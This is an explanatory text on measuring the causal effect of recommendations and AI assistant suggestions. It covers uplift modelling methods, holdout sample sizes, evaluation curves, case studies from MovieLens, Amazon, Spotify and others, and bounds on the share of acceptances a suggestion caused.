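The second choice is the closest equivalent of a ghost ad. When Louboutin stops advertising, a competitor may take the space, so part of the advertisement's value is keeping competitors out. A trial that replaced the advertisement with one about sea turtles would miss this. If only 20% of users would book the restaurant when the assistant suggests a rival, the uplift is 10 points compared with suggesting the rival and 6 points compared with making no suggestion. The restaurant's owner would probably care more about the 10 points. Estimating how many people would have gone there unprompted requires the comparison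 with no suggestion.

### The MovieLens experiment

The MovieLens experiment from the first section randomised by item. Aridor and colleagues ranked each user's 750 films by predicted rating and went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one film each to the recommendation, exposure-only and control groups. Each group therefore had 250 films per user, with almost the same spread of predicted ratings as the other two. Aridor registered the design in *The Value of Recommender Systems* (2021), six weeks after the first users joined but more than five months before data collection was due to end.

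The researchers invited 4,572 active users, of whom 1,452 enrolled, and the main analysis covers 1,006. When participants visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films. For each film they hadn't watched, they predicted their rating and said how certain they were. The films came from the recommendation and exposure-only groups, never from the control group. The home page then showed eight "top picks", all from the recommendation group.

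MovieLens doesn't stream films, so the researchers had to rely on what users reported watching. One measure counted any film a user rated during the trial. A stricter measure counted a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date.

| Films compared | Measure | Watched in control group | Added by exposure | Further added by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | Stricter | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
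| Threes with a film in the survey or top picks | Stricter | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Threes with a film in the survey or top picks | Any rating | 1.2% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

The first row is an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes many films that never reached the survey or the home page. The researchers prefer the second row, which leaves out most of those films. The grouping in threes identifies the control films that belong in the comparison, as a ghost ad does. Users watched about 3.2% of the films in the recommendation group, against 1.2% of the control films. The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the gain over the control group, but its regression adds them to the effect of exposure, for a total of 2 points.

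In the third row, exposure accounts for almost half of the total effect. The survey also asked for ratings of films people had already seen, so many of these ratings probably came from old viewings. This is a good reason to prefer the stricter measure, but the conclusion that exposure matters little depends on using that measure.

The surveys were meant to test whether recommendations work by informing people. Among films that the site didn't recommend, people were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. They were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to watch the films they were least certain about than those they were most certain about. On average, though, a recommendation had no detectable effect on users' certainty or on how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. For films with the highest possible uncertainty,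 the estimates imply that a recommendation lowered uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating about 0.05 stars closer to the prediction.

These changes are in the direction expected from an informational effect, but they are tiny. Going by the associations above, they would raise viewing by about 0.1 points, far less than 1.8. Aridor and colleagues point out that their test is conservative, because anyone persuaded by a recommendation to watch a film straight away had no expectation to report in the next survey. Even so, the belief data support the informational explanation less strongly than the viewing figures seem to.

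Recommendations also led users to look up more films. The share of films whose details page a user opened rose 4.5 percentage points from 1.2%, while exposure had no effect. This may be partly because the home page linked to the details pages and the survey didn't.

Moving people towards the site's prediction may not make them better informed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used later MovieLens surveys to compare 551 expected ratings with the ratings the same people eventually gave. Those later ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the users' own expectations and 0.34 with the site's predictions. But users ignored 98.8% of the survey prompts and rated few of the films they were asked about, so these cases may not be typical.

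The viewing and belief figures come from the 2022 version of the MovieLens paper. The latest version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), still concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

### How many users a holdout needs

Even with a perfect random draw, the two groups will differ a little by chance. The number of users it takes to tell an effect from chance depends on the size of the effect:

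users per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ is the booking rate with the suggestion and p₀ is the baseline rate. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of detecting an effect when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

For rates of 30% and 24%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1824)/0.0036, or about 850 users per group. For 25% and 24%, it gives about 29,000. The second effect is a sixth the size of the first but takes 34 times as many users to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

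Detecting an effect takes fewer users than measuring it precisely. With 850 users per group and an observed difference of 6 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. Narrowing the interval to one point either side of the estimate would take about 15,000 users per group.

Companies often want a small holdout because they expect to lose money on every suggestion they withhold. With 5% of users in the holdout, the restaurant trial needs about 8,400 users, compared with 1,700 in an even split. But only about 420 users go without suggestions, half as many as in the even split, so a large company may well prefer the smaller holdout.

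Measuring effects on spending is much harder. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 large advertising experiments with American retailers and financial firms. In a typical retail campaign, the advertising cost 14 cents per person and had to raise average sales by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. But sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. With 100,000 people in each group, a trial would miss the 35-cent effect 74% of the time. To meet the standard used for the restaurant, it would need about 720,000 people per group.

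Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, report that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. But larger trials can detect effects. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, pooled 432 experiments with an average of 4 million users each and found a median increase of 8% in purchases and other actions the advertisers wanted.

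The restaurant trial is easier because it measures a single yes-or-no choice that the suggestion is directly about. If the company instead asked whether suggestions make people spend more on eating out, it would face the same problem as the retailers.

In a company's records, differences between the people who see an advertisement and those who don't can hide its effect, so Lewis and Rao don't conclude that companies should go back to analysing those records. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, it pays for itself by persuading one viewer in 6,000. If viewers were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than non-viewers, that difference would be 600 times as large as the effect the company is looking for.

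## Which users and which suggestions show the largest effect?

The average uplift of 6 percentage points can hide large differences between users. Suppose a third of the restaurant assistant's users are regulars at the restaurant and the rest are newcomers, with these booking rates (they replace the figures for regulars in earlier sections):

| Users | Share of users | Book if suggested | Book if not suggested | Uplift |
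|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 1/3 | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Newcomers | 2/3 | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Everyone | 1 | 30% | 24% | 6 points |

A model that ranks users by uplift puts newcomers first, even though regulars are more likely to accept a suggestion. If the assistant had 12,000 users and could make only 4,000 suggestions, giving them all to regulars would be followed by 2,480 bookings, but the suggestions would cause only 80 of these. Giving them all to newcomers would be followed by 560 bookings, and the suggestions would cause 320 of these.

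Uplift among users with given characteristics is called conditional uplift, or in statistics the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among users with characteristics x

With only two groups, an analyst can estimate τ(x) directly from a holdout. But a company may know hundreds of characteristics of each user, and most combinations of them describe too few people to compare. Uplift modelling is a set of methods for estimating conditional uplift from many characteristics at once.

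### The marketing origin of uplift modelling

Radcliffe and Surry became interested in the problem around 1996, while consulting and building software for marketers. Marketers already knew to measure a campaign against a control group, but they chose whom to contact using models that didn't include data from the control group. Radcliffe and Surry published a first method in 1999, called "differential response modelling". Analysts at Fidelity Investments and Charles Schwab later developed their own versions, called "true lift" and "net lift".

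The bank mailing in the first section shows how uplift modeling can improve targeting. Radcliffe and Surry describe what appears to be the same case and name the bank as US Bank. An uplift model picked a different 30% of customers than the conventional model did, and mailing only those customers produced 90% of the extra sales that the bank got from mailing everyone. As in the first account, the figures come from people who sold the method.

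### How the algorithms work

The simplest method uses two models. An analyst trains one on users who got the suggestion and the other on users in the holdout, then subtracts their predictions:

estimated uplift = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

Here μ₁(x) is the predicted booking rate with the suggestion and μ₀(x) is the predicted rate without it. If both models were perfect, their difference would give the exact uplift. In practice, each model mainly captures what predicts booking, which may differ from what predicts uplift.

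Radcliffe and Surry show this with 64,000 artificial customers, each with two characteristics that range from 0 to 99. The first strongly affects spending but has no effect on uplift. The second affects only uplift, which rises from about 3 to 8 as it increases. Two separate decision trees divided customers only by the first characteristic. The difference between their predictions varied from 4.6 to 6.5 across groups, and all of that variation was noise. A tree built to find differences in uplift used the second characteristic and got the pattern roughly right. Two linear regressions did much better than the two separate trees, so the failure depends partly on the type of model.

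Subtracting a model of untreated people's outcomes from a model of treated people's outcomes can also show an effect that doesn't exist. In *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Kennedy (2020) simulated a treatment that had no effect on anyone. On one side of the data, 90% of people got the treatment, and on the other, only 10% did. The outcome varied in a complicated way that was identical with and without treatment. But each model had little data on one side and so made different errors there, and the difference between the models looked like an effect that varied from person to person.

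A second method gives each user a new outcome whose average is the uplift, so that an analyst can use a single ordinary prediction model. Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016), in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, call it the transformed outcome. If p is the probability of getting the suggestion:

Y* = Y/p for users who got the suggestion
Y* = −Y/(1 − p) for users who did not

When half the users see the suggestion, a booking counts as +2 if the user saw it and −2 if they didn't. Users who don't book count as 0. For newcomers, the average is ½ × 0.14 × 2 − ½ × 0.06 × 2 = 0.08, which is the correct uplift of 8 percentage points.

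However, these scores are noisy. A regular who would book either way gets +2 or −2 depending on which group they are randomly assigned to, although the suggestion has no effect on them. If only 5% of users are in the holdout, each booking there counts as −20, so a few bookings can change the estimate substantially. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) applies similar weights to recommended items and limits their size, which reduces the noise but adds some bias.

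Uplift trees take a third approach. A decision tree divides users into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has booked before. An ordinary tree picks questions that separate people who book from people who don't, while an uplift tree picks questions that separate high uplift from low uplift. The obvious rule is to choose the question with the largest difference in uplift between the two sides, but this favours tiny groups with extreme results. Radcliffe and Surry instead score each question by how clearly the difference stands out from chance:

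score = (n − 4) × (U₁ − U₂)² / [(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + 1/N₃ + 1/N₄) × S]

U₁ and U₂ are the uplifts on the two sides, and n is the total number of users. N₁ to N₄ are the numbers of users in the four cells, with and without the suggestion on each side. S measures how much bookings vary within those cells. It is the sum of N × r × (1 − r) over the four cells, where N is a cell's number of users and r is its booking rate.

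In a hypothetical trial with 12,000 users, half are in the holdout. Dividing the users into regulars and newcomers gives a 6-point difference in uplift and a score of about 17. Sixty of the users plan their evenings before breakfast. Of the 30 who saw the suggestion, 15 booked, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't, so this group's uplift is about 21 points higher than everyone else's. A rule that picks the largest difference in uplift would divide users by this habit, even though the score is only 3.3.

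Even with a good rule, a tree chooses its groups partly because they looked unusual in the data, so it tends to exaggerate their uplift. Gutierrez and Gérardy describe the economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens's "honest" tree, that uses one random half of the data to choose the groups and the other half to measure uplift within them. This removes the exaggeration but leaves less data for each step.

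A causal forest grows many such trees on random samples of the data and combines them. To estimate Maria's conditional uplift, it weights other users by how often they land in the same group as her. Roughly speaking, it then compares bookings with and without the suggestion among these similar users. The estimates change more smoothly from user to user than a single tree's, and depend less on which question came first.

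Doubly robust learners combine the two-model method with a correction. They start from μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), then adjust for how far each user's actual choice differed from the prediction:

φ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (Y − μ₁(x))/p for users who got the suggestion
φ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) − (Y − μ₀(x))/(1 − p) for users who did not

The analyst then trains a final model to predict φ from users' characteristics. Suppose the first two models predict that newcomers book at 20% with the suggestion and 6% without it, a difference of 14 points. The 6% is correct, but newcomers who saw the suggestion actually book at 14%, which is 6 points less than predicted. With p = ½, this lowers their average φ by 12 points, to 2. The average for newcomers in the holdout stays at 14, so the overall average is 8 points, which matches the true effect of 14% minus 6%.

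"Doubly robust" means that errors in the prediction models do little harm if the treatment probabilities are right, and errors in the probabilities do little harm if the models are right. In a randomised trial the company sets the probabilities, so better prediction models mainly reduce noise. For regulars, the transformed outcome has about two and a half times the variance of φ computed with accurate models. In Kennedy's simulation, where the true effect was zero, estimates from weighting alone had nearly 20 times the variance of doubly robust estimates.

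Kennedy's version also splits the data into three parts, two for training the first-stage models and one for training the final model. The analyst can then rotate the parts and average the results, which is called cross-fitting. This way, every user contributes to the final estimate, but the models used to calculate a user's φ are never trained on that user's data.

### Checking a model when nobody's uplift is visible

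Nobody can observe Maria's individual uplift, so an analyst has to check the model's predictions on groups. The analyst takes users from a randomised trial whose data wasn't used to train the model, sorts them by predicted uplift, and estimates how many extra bookings would come from making the suggestion only to those with the highest predictions.

If the first t users include both treated users and holdout users, an estimate is

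extra bookings = (booking rate with suggestion − booking rate without) × t

Plotting this for every t gives an uplift curve. For the 12,000 users, the expected values are:

| Users who get the suggestion | Newcomers first | Random order | Regulars first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 320 | 240 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 640 | 480 | 400 |
| 12,000 | 720 | 720 | 720 |

All three columns end at 720 because the order stops mattering once everyone gets the suggestion. The Qini curve, named after the Gini coefficient for inequality, is almost the same as the uplift curve, but its original form counts extra bookings only among the treated users in the test. Radcliffe and Surry summarise a curve by the area between it and the line for random targeting. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, that area is the average advantage over random targeting across all cut-offs. On the uplift curve, it is +80 bookings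 for the ranking that starts with newcomers and −80 for the one that starts with regulars. The acceptance model can predict bookings very well and still be worse than choosing users at random.

A single number can hide useful differences between models, since one may be better at choosing the first tenth of users and another at choosing the first half. Curves can also rise above their end point when the lowest-ranked users react against the suggestion, because leaving them out then produces more bookings than including everyone.

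Qini measures only how well a model ranks users by uplift. A model that predicted an uplift of 90 points for newcomers and 80 for regulars would get the same score as one that predicted 8 and 2. An analyst who cares about the size of the effects also has to check calibration, for example by sorting users into ten groups by predicted uplift and comparing each group's average prediction with the difference in average outcome between its treated and holdout users. Both checks are necessary, because if the average uplift is 6 points, a model that predicts 6 for every user is calibrated on average but doesn't show which users the suggestions affect most.

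Another option is to score a model by its average squared error against the transformed outcome Y*. Gutierrez and Gérardy show that, with enough data, the model with the lowest error against Y* also has the lowest error against the true conditional uplift. But Y* is so noisy that the scores barely differ. In the restaurant trial, a model that predicts 6 points for everyone has an expected error of 1.0764, and one that predicts the correct uplift for each group has 1.0756. In a small test, the worse model could easily have the lower error by chance.

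### Testing whether the differences are real

A causal forest will usually predict different effects for different users even if the suggestion affects everyone equally. Before acting on these predictions, an analyst should test whether the effect varies at all.

For two groups chosen in advance, the test compares their uplifts. Detecting that newcomers' uplift is 6 points higher than regulars' requires about 7,400 users, compared with 1,700 to detect an average uplift of 6 points. The comparison between groups requires more users because it uses four booking rates, each of which adds noise and is estimated from only part of the sample.

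Searching for groups with larger effects makes false discoveries likely. If uplift were the same for everyone, an analyst who tried 20 unrelated ways of dividing users would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. To guard against this, the analyst can search for differences in one part of the data and test them in another.

If a model predicts a different uplift for each user, an analyst can estimate how much the actual uplift rises when the predicted uplift rises by one point. If this slope is near 1, the predicted differences are about the right size. If the data can't rule out a slope of 0, the predicted differences may be noise.

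Identifying the people who respond most is hard even with plenty of data. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied an experiment on reminders to renew financial aid applications, which covered more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York over two years. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The half of students with the higher effects predicted by a causal forest gained about 3 to 5 percentage points more than the other half. But the forest's estimates for individual students were noisy, and a much simpler model did better.

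The simple model predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumed that the reminder multiplied everyone's odds by the same amount. If the odds rise by a factor of 1.3, for example, a student with a 50% chance gains 6.5 points, while one with a 5% chance gains 1.4 and one with a 90% chance gains 2.1. Prioritizing students whose predicted chances were in the middle worked best. Athey and colleagues estimate that, in one of the years, reminding half of the students under their preferred policy would have achieved about 75% of the benefit.

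Many organisations contact the people who seem least likely to act without help. In this experiment, that would have worked very badly, and contacting the students *most* likely to apply would have worked well. The restaurant example shows the opposite pattern, with newcomers having both the lower baseline and the higher uplift. So an analyst can't assume that a low baseline means a large effect, or that ranking by likely acceptance always picks the wrong people.

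### Recommenders that rank by uplift

Recommender systems can apply the same methods to items as well as users, and so rank the games console from the first section above the shampoo. In *Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders*, Sato, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained recommenders to favour items that users bought after a recommendation and, with lower priority, items that users didn't buy when the shop hadn't recommended them. They included the second kind because a recommendation might have led those users to buy, whereas it couldn't have caused a purchase that a user made without one. In tests on past shopping records, without live customers, these recommenders had higher estimated uplift than the alternatives in most cases. A conventional recommender tended to suggest popular items, while the uplift version suggested impulse purchases such as pasta sauce and ready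 meals.

*Mitigating Targeting Bias in Content Recommendation with Causal Bandits*, by Zhao, Goodman and colleagues, describes a related method that Amazon tried on its shopping site, where panels of recommendations compete for space on a page. The system credited a panel with everything a customer bought within a set period after seeing it, such as 100 minutes, so panels aimed at big spenders looked effective. One such panel had an average score of 7.70, compared with 6.14 for a panel aimed at all customers. After the researchers subtracted what a model predicted these customers would have done without the panels, the big-spender panel scored 0.15 and the panel for all customers scored 0.24.

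In five live experiments in 2022, ranking by estimated uplift improved Amazon's overall measure by 0.05% to 0.13%, though some of these gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The team estimated the baseline in two ways, by randomly hiding panels and by using occasions when customers didn't scroll down to them. The second method gave a baseline 5–10% higher, perhaps because customers who don't scroll already know what they want. In the one experiment that compared both methods, the version without randomisation gained 0.13% and the randomised version gained 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues think that hiding panels may have hurt the randomised version, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show which version was better.

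*From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain at LinkedIn, of 7.2% in a measure of long-term value from marketing in the site's feed. The system chose marketing by its estimated effect on members, but it also changed how the company explored new options and divided up limited space. The experiment tested these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing marketing by its estimated effect.

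### Spotify's attempt to drop unnecessary recommendations

Spotify used uplift to leave out recommendations for music and podcasts that people would have found anyway. The company already withheld some recommendations at random, and *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) used this holdout to extend an existing model.

The original model was a neural network that predicted p₁, the probability that a listener plays an item after seeing it recommended. The researchers added a second output, or "head", to predict p₀, the probability that the listener plays it without the recommendation. Each head learned only from its own kind of data:

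training error = average error of p₁ on recommended items + average error of p₀ on withheld items

The two heads shared the earlier layers of the network, so both kinds of data influenced how the model represented listeners and content.

Calculating p₁ − p₀ would be misleading here because Spotify counted plays over different periods. It counted a play after a recommendation only if it came within minutes or hours, but it counted plays over two days when it withheld the recommendation. Suppose that 20% of listeners play an album soon after seeing it recommended, and 45% have played it within two days. Without the recommendation, 40% play it within two days. The true two-day uplift is 5 points, but subtracting the two recorded rates gives 20 − 40 = −20 points. The two sets of data also differed in that about 30% of the recommendations Spotify's servers sent out didn't match what appeared on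 listeners' screens.

The researchers set two thresholds instead of subtracting p₀ from p₁. Spotify would show a recommendation only if p₁ was above a floor and p₀ was below a ceiling. This removes many sure things, but it is not the same as ranking by uplift. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 50%, the rule would show an item whose chance of being played rises from 45% to 46%, and withhold one whose chance rises from 55% to 95%.

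In a two-week test on millions of users, adding the ceiling reduced the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%. Spotify could therefore show fewer recommendations with little or no loss of listening.

Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the recommendations from Spotify's production model were already incremental, meaning that the listener would not have discovered the content otherwise. The experiment doesn't support this number, because the researchers set the thresholds in advance to cut recommendations by a target amount while keeping listening roughly steady. If they had aimed for a 3% cut and listening had held up, the same reasoning would have given 97%.

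The remaining 93% also include recommendations that had no effect. Many listeners were probably lost causes, who ignored the recommendation and wouldn't have played the item without it either. The ceiling on p₀ doesn't exclude them. Uplift can't exceed the acceptance rate, so all of the 93% could have caused plays only if listeners played at least 93% of what Spotify showed them.

The small change in listening doesn't settle the matter either. If the withheld recommendations were as effective as the rest, and recommendations caused a share s of the listening in the test, withholding 7.1% of recommendations would reduce listening by 7.1% × s. The confidence interval includes a fall of up to 0.86%, so the result is compatible with equal effectiveness if s is below about 12%. If s was much higher, the withheld recommendations were less effective than average, as the researchers intended. Also,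 the 7.1% cut is relative to the new model without the ceiling, whereas the 93% claim is about the old model.

Spotify could test the claim more directly by counting plays over the same two days for everyone, with and without recommendations. The difference would show the uplift from the recommendations the ceiling removes and from those it keeps.

### Targeting persuadable users and protecting them

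A marketer looks for persuadables to target. An auditor, such as a regulator or a team within the company, could use the same model to find out whose choices the assistant is shaping. In the restaurant example, both would be most interested in newcomers. The marketer would send them more suggestions, while the auditor would investigate why the suggestion affects them so much, for example whether it informs them or only saves them effort.

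A marketer with a limited budget only needs a model that ranks the best prospects correctly, while an auditor needs good estimates for all groups, including people whom the suggestion puts off. If a suggestion raises bookings by 10 percentage points among half of the users and lowers them by 10 among the other half, its average uplift is zero, although it affects many people. Even within a group, uplift gives only bounds on the share of acceptances that the assistant caused.

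Ranking suggestions by uplift rewards an assistant only for changing what users choose, because uplift subtracts the chance that they would have made the same choice anyway. Maximising acceptance also rewards it for learning what they want. Suppose suggesting Maria's favourite restaurant raises her chance of booking it from 60% to 62%, while suggesting a new one raises her chance of booking that one from 6% to 14%. An assistant that ranks by uplift would suggest the new restaurant, whether or not she would enjoy it more.

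That can be good for users, since a recommender that only suggests what they would have chosen anyway is of little use. But the calculation counts a welcome discovery the same as a regretted impulse purchase. A company can reduce the problem by measuring uplift in something users care about, such as how they rate the meal afterwards. It can also limit side effects. Wei and colleagues let LinkedIn cap the total estimated effect of its marketing on other "guardrail" measures, and Spotify checked that listeners' satisfaction had not fallen. These safeguards are only as good as the measures they use, and users may be satisfied even when a recommender has steered them.

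### People who don't ask for advice

The people an assistant would influence most may not be the ones who use it. *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) studied this in a trial of advice on prescription drug insurance for older Americans. Of the 29,451 California patients invited in 2016, 1,185 enrolled. A control group got a reminder and links to public information. A second group could use an online tool that showed each plan's estimated cost and quality rating. A third group got the same tool with an algorithm's score for each plan and a "recommended for you" label on the top three. Both versions listed the plans in the same order.

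In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. Information alone raised this by about 1 point, which could be chance, and adding the algorithm's advice raised it by 8 points. The published version of the study, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), estimates that people with the advice were willing to pay 37% less for an extra quality star than people with only the information. The advice therefore seems to have changed how people weighed cost against quality. But they made these choices during the trial, so the result shows an effect on their choices and doesn't establish a lasting change in their preferences.

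Among people offered the version of the tool with advice, those who used it were 27 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who didn't. Bundorf and colleagues estimate that the tool caused 10 of these points. The other 17 arose because people who were already inclined to switch were more likely to use the tool.

The researchers then trained a causal forest on the people in the trial and used it to predict the effect on everyone they had invited. The predicted effect on switching was 3 to 4 points larger for people who hadn't enrolled than for those who had. It was also larger for older people, and especially for those who rarely or never used their online medical records. The researchers concluded that the people who would respond most to the advice were the least likely to seek it.

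This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. With so few participants, the test for differences in effect could not rule out that the advice affected everyone equally. The forest also had to extrapolate from people who enrolled to people who declined, who may differ in ways that the model's ten characteristics don't capture. If the conclusion is right, a trial among an assistant's existing users would underestimate the assistant's influence on other people, for instance if an insurer built it into the standard enrolment form.

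## What share of accepted suggestions did the assistant cause?

Of every 100 users who see the restaurant suggestion, 30 book. The caused share is the fraction of those 30 who would not have booked without the suggestion. Sharma and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of the Amazon clicks they studied would have happened anyway, which puts the caused share of those clicks at 25% or less.

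In mix A from the first section, the suggestion put nobody off, so the caused share is the uplift divided by the acceptance rate, which is 6/30, or 20%. In mix B, 10% of users are persuadables, so the caused share is 10/30, or 33%, but no trial can distinguish the two mixes.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a starker example. Half of users click under the old version of a website, and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led one half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. The uplift is zero either way, but the share of clicks under the new version that the change caused could be anything from 0% to 100%.

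### Deriving the range

Statisticians call the caused share the probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2000, defines it as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a possible cause, given that both occurred. The paper also shows what a trial can establish about this probability.

Let p₁ be the acceptance rate and p₀ the baseline rate. Users who book after seeing the suggestion are persuadables or sure things, and users who book without it are sure things or people whom the suggestion would put off:

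p₁ = persuadables + sure things
p₀ = put off + sure things

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the sure things:

persuadables = (p₁ − p₀) + put off

caused share = persuadables / p₁ = (uplift + share put off) / p₁

The trial supplies everything here except the share put off. That share can't be negative, so there are at least p₁ − p₀ persuadables, and of course at least zero. There can't be more persuadables than people who accept, which is p₁. There also can't be more than 1 − p₀, the share of users who wouldn't choose the option unprompted. Dividing these limits by p₁ gives the range:

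max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ caused share ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

Tian and Pearl prove that the two rates alone can't narrow it further, since some mix of users fits every value in between.

| Suggestion | p₁ | p₀ | Lowest caused share | Highest caused share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 30% | 24% | 20% | 100% |
| Shampoo | 95% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| Games console | 50% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The shampoo range is narrow because only 10% of shoppers would leave without shampoo if the shop didn't recommend it, so nearly everyone who accepts must be someone who would have bought it anyway. The console range is narrow because few people would buy one unprompted, so the recommendation can't put many buyers off. Neither limit applies to the restaurant. Its booking rates don't rule out the implausible case where the suggestion drove away all 24% who were going to book and brought in a different 30%,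 which would make the caused share 100%.

Courts deciding whether a drug or chemical caused a particular illness have often required the risk with exposure to be more than twice the risk without it, as Tian and Pearl note. The lower limit on the caused share is 1 − p₀/p₁, so when p₁ is more than double p₀, that share is above one-half and exposure "more probably than not" caused the illness. By this standard, the recommendation probably caused any given console purchase. It probably did not cause a given shampoo purchase, because the caused share is at most 11%. The trial results are not enough to decide either way for a restaurant booking.

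All these figures treat p₁ and p₀ as known exactly. With 850 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the restaurant's lower limit runs from about 6% to 32%.

### Assuming that suggestions put nobody off

If the suggestion puts nobody off, the caused share equals the lower limit, which is 20% for the restaurant. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease.

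An analyst who doubts the assumption can relax it gradually. Each percentage point of users whom the restaurant suggestion puts off adds 3.3 points to the caused share. An analyst confident that the suggestion puts off at most 2% of users can therefore report a caused share of 20% to 27%, which is much more useful than 20% to 100%.

In experiments, people sometimes react against advice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, asked 130 students to choose between four granola bars. When a health magazine recommended one of the two best bars, 71% chose it. When the magazine advised against the same bar, 93% chose it. In a second experiment, 95% went against such advice when they might receive the bar they picked, compared with 44% when they would get one at random.

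These groups were small, with about 16 to 25 students in each, and the result threatens the assumption less than it first appears to. The backlash came when the advice contradicted what people already thought, and recommending a bar that already looked good didn't provoke one. A restaurant suggestion can only put off a user who was about to book that restaurant, and in that case the advice agrees with them.

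But people sometimes reject a suggestion that agrees with what they already wanted. Fitzsimons and Lehmann retell Jack Brehm's example of a man who usually plays golf on Sundays. When his wife tells him he has to play because she wants him out of the house, he suddenly prefers to potter in his workshop. A suggestion could have the same effect if it feels like an order, looks like an advertisement or reminds people of a complaint. The assumption seems safer when the suggestion is unobtrusive and the user has no strong feelings about what it suggests.

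Data can sometimes disprove the assumption that the suggestion puts nobody off. If any group of users has clearly negative uplift, the suggestion puts some of them off. Tian and Pearl add a check that applies when users normally choose whether to get the suggestion. If the suggestion puts nobody off, the booking rate outside the trial must lie between the trial's two rates, here 24% and 30%. Passing both checks proves little, because a larger number of persuadables can mask the users who are put off.

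If booking is partly a matter of luck, "nobody is put off" might mean only that the suggestion never lowers anyone's *probability* of booking. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives a range for the caused share under this weaker assumption, where the usual version gives a single value. Suppose every user has a 24% chance of booking without the suggestion and a 30% chance with it, and the two outcomes are independent. Then 76% of those who booked with the suggestion would not have booked without it. But it would be odd to say that the suggestion caused 76% of the bookings, since most of the difference between the two outcomes is chance. For choices like this, the caused share depends on an assumption about luck that no trial can check, so uplift is the safer figure to report.

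### Narrowing the range

Information about users can narrow the range without any assumption about who is put off. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, and Kallus both calculate the limits within each group and then combine them. With the regulars and newcomers from the previous section, the calculation goes like this:

| Users | Share of users | p₁ | p₀ | Fewest persuadables | Most persuadables |
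|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 1/3 | 62% | 60% | 2% | 40% |
| Newcomers | 2/3 | 14% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Everyone | 1 | 30% | 24% | 6% | 22.7% |

Dividing the bottom row by the 30% acceptance rate gives a caused share of 20% to 76%. The upper limit falls from 100% because 60% of regulars would book unprompted, so at most 40% of them can be persuadables, and a caused share of 100% would require more.

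The lower limit stays at 20% because uplift is positive in both groups. It rises when a suggestion attracts one group and repels another. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives a numerical example that applies well to suggestions. In half of the users, the suggestion raises the rate of choosing an option from 10% to 40%. In the other half, it lowers the rate from 80% to 10%. The overall rate drops from 45% to 25%, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that the suggestion backfired and could not rule out a caused share of zero. But at least 30% of the first half, or 15% of all users, are persuadables, so the suggestion caused at least 15/25, or 60%, of the acceptances.

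Finer groups narrow the range further, but rarely to a single number. Kallus proves that the range becomes a single number only if, within every group, either everyone or no one chooses the option under at least one of the two conditions. For instance, if newcomers never booked without a suggestion, suggestions would have caused every booking they made after receiving one.

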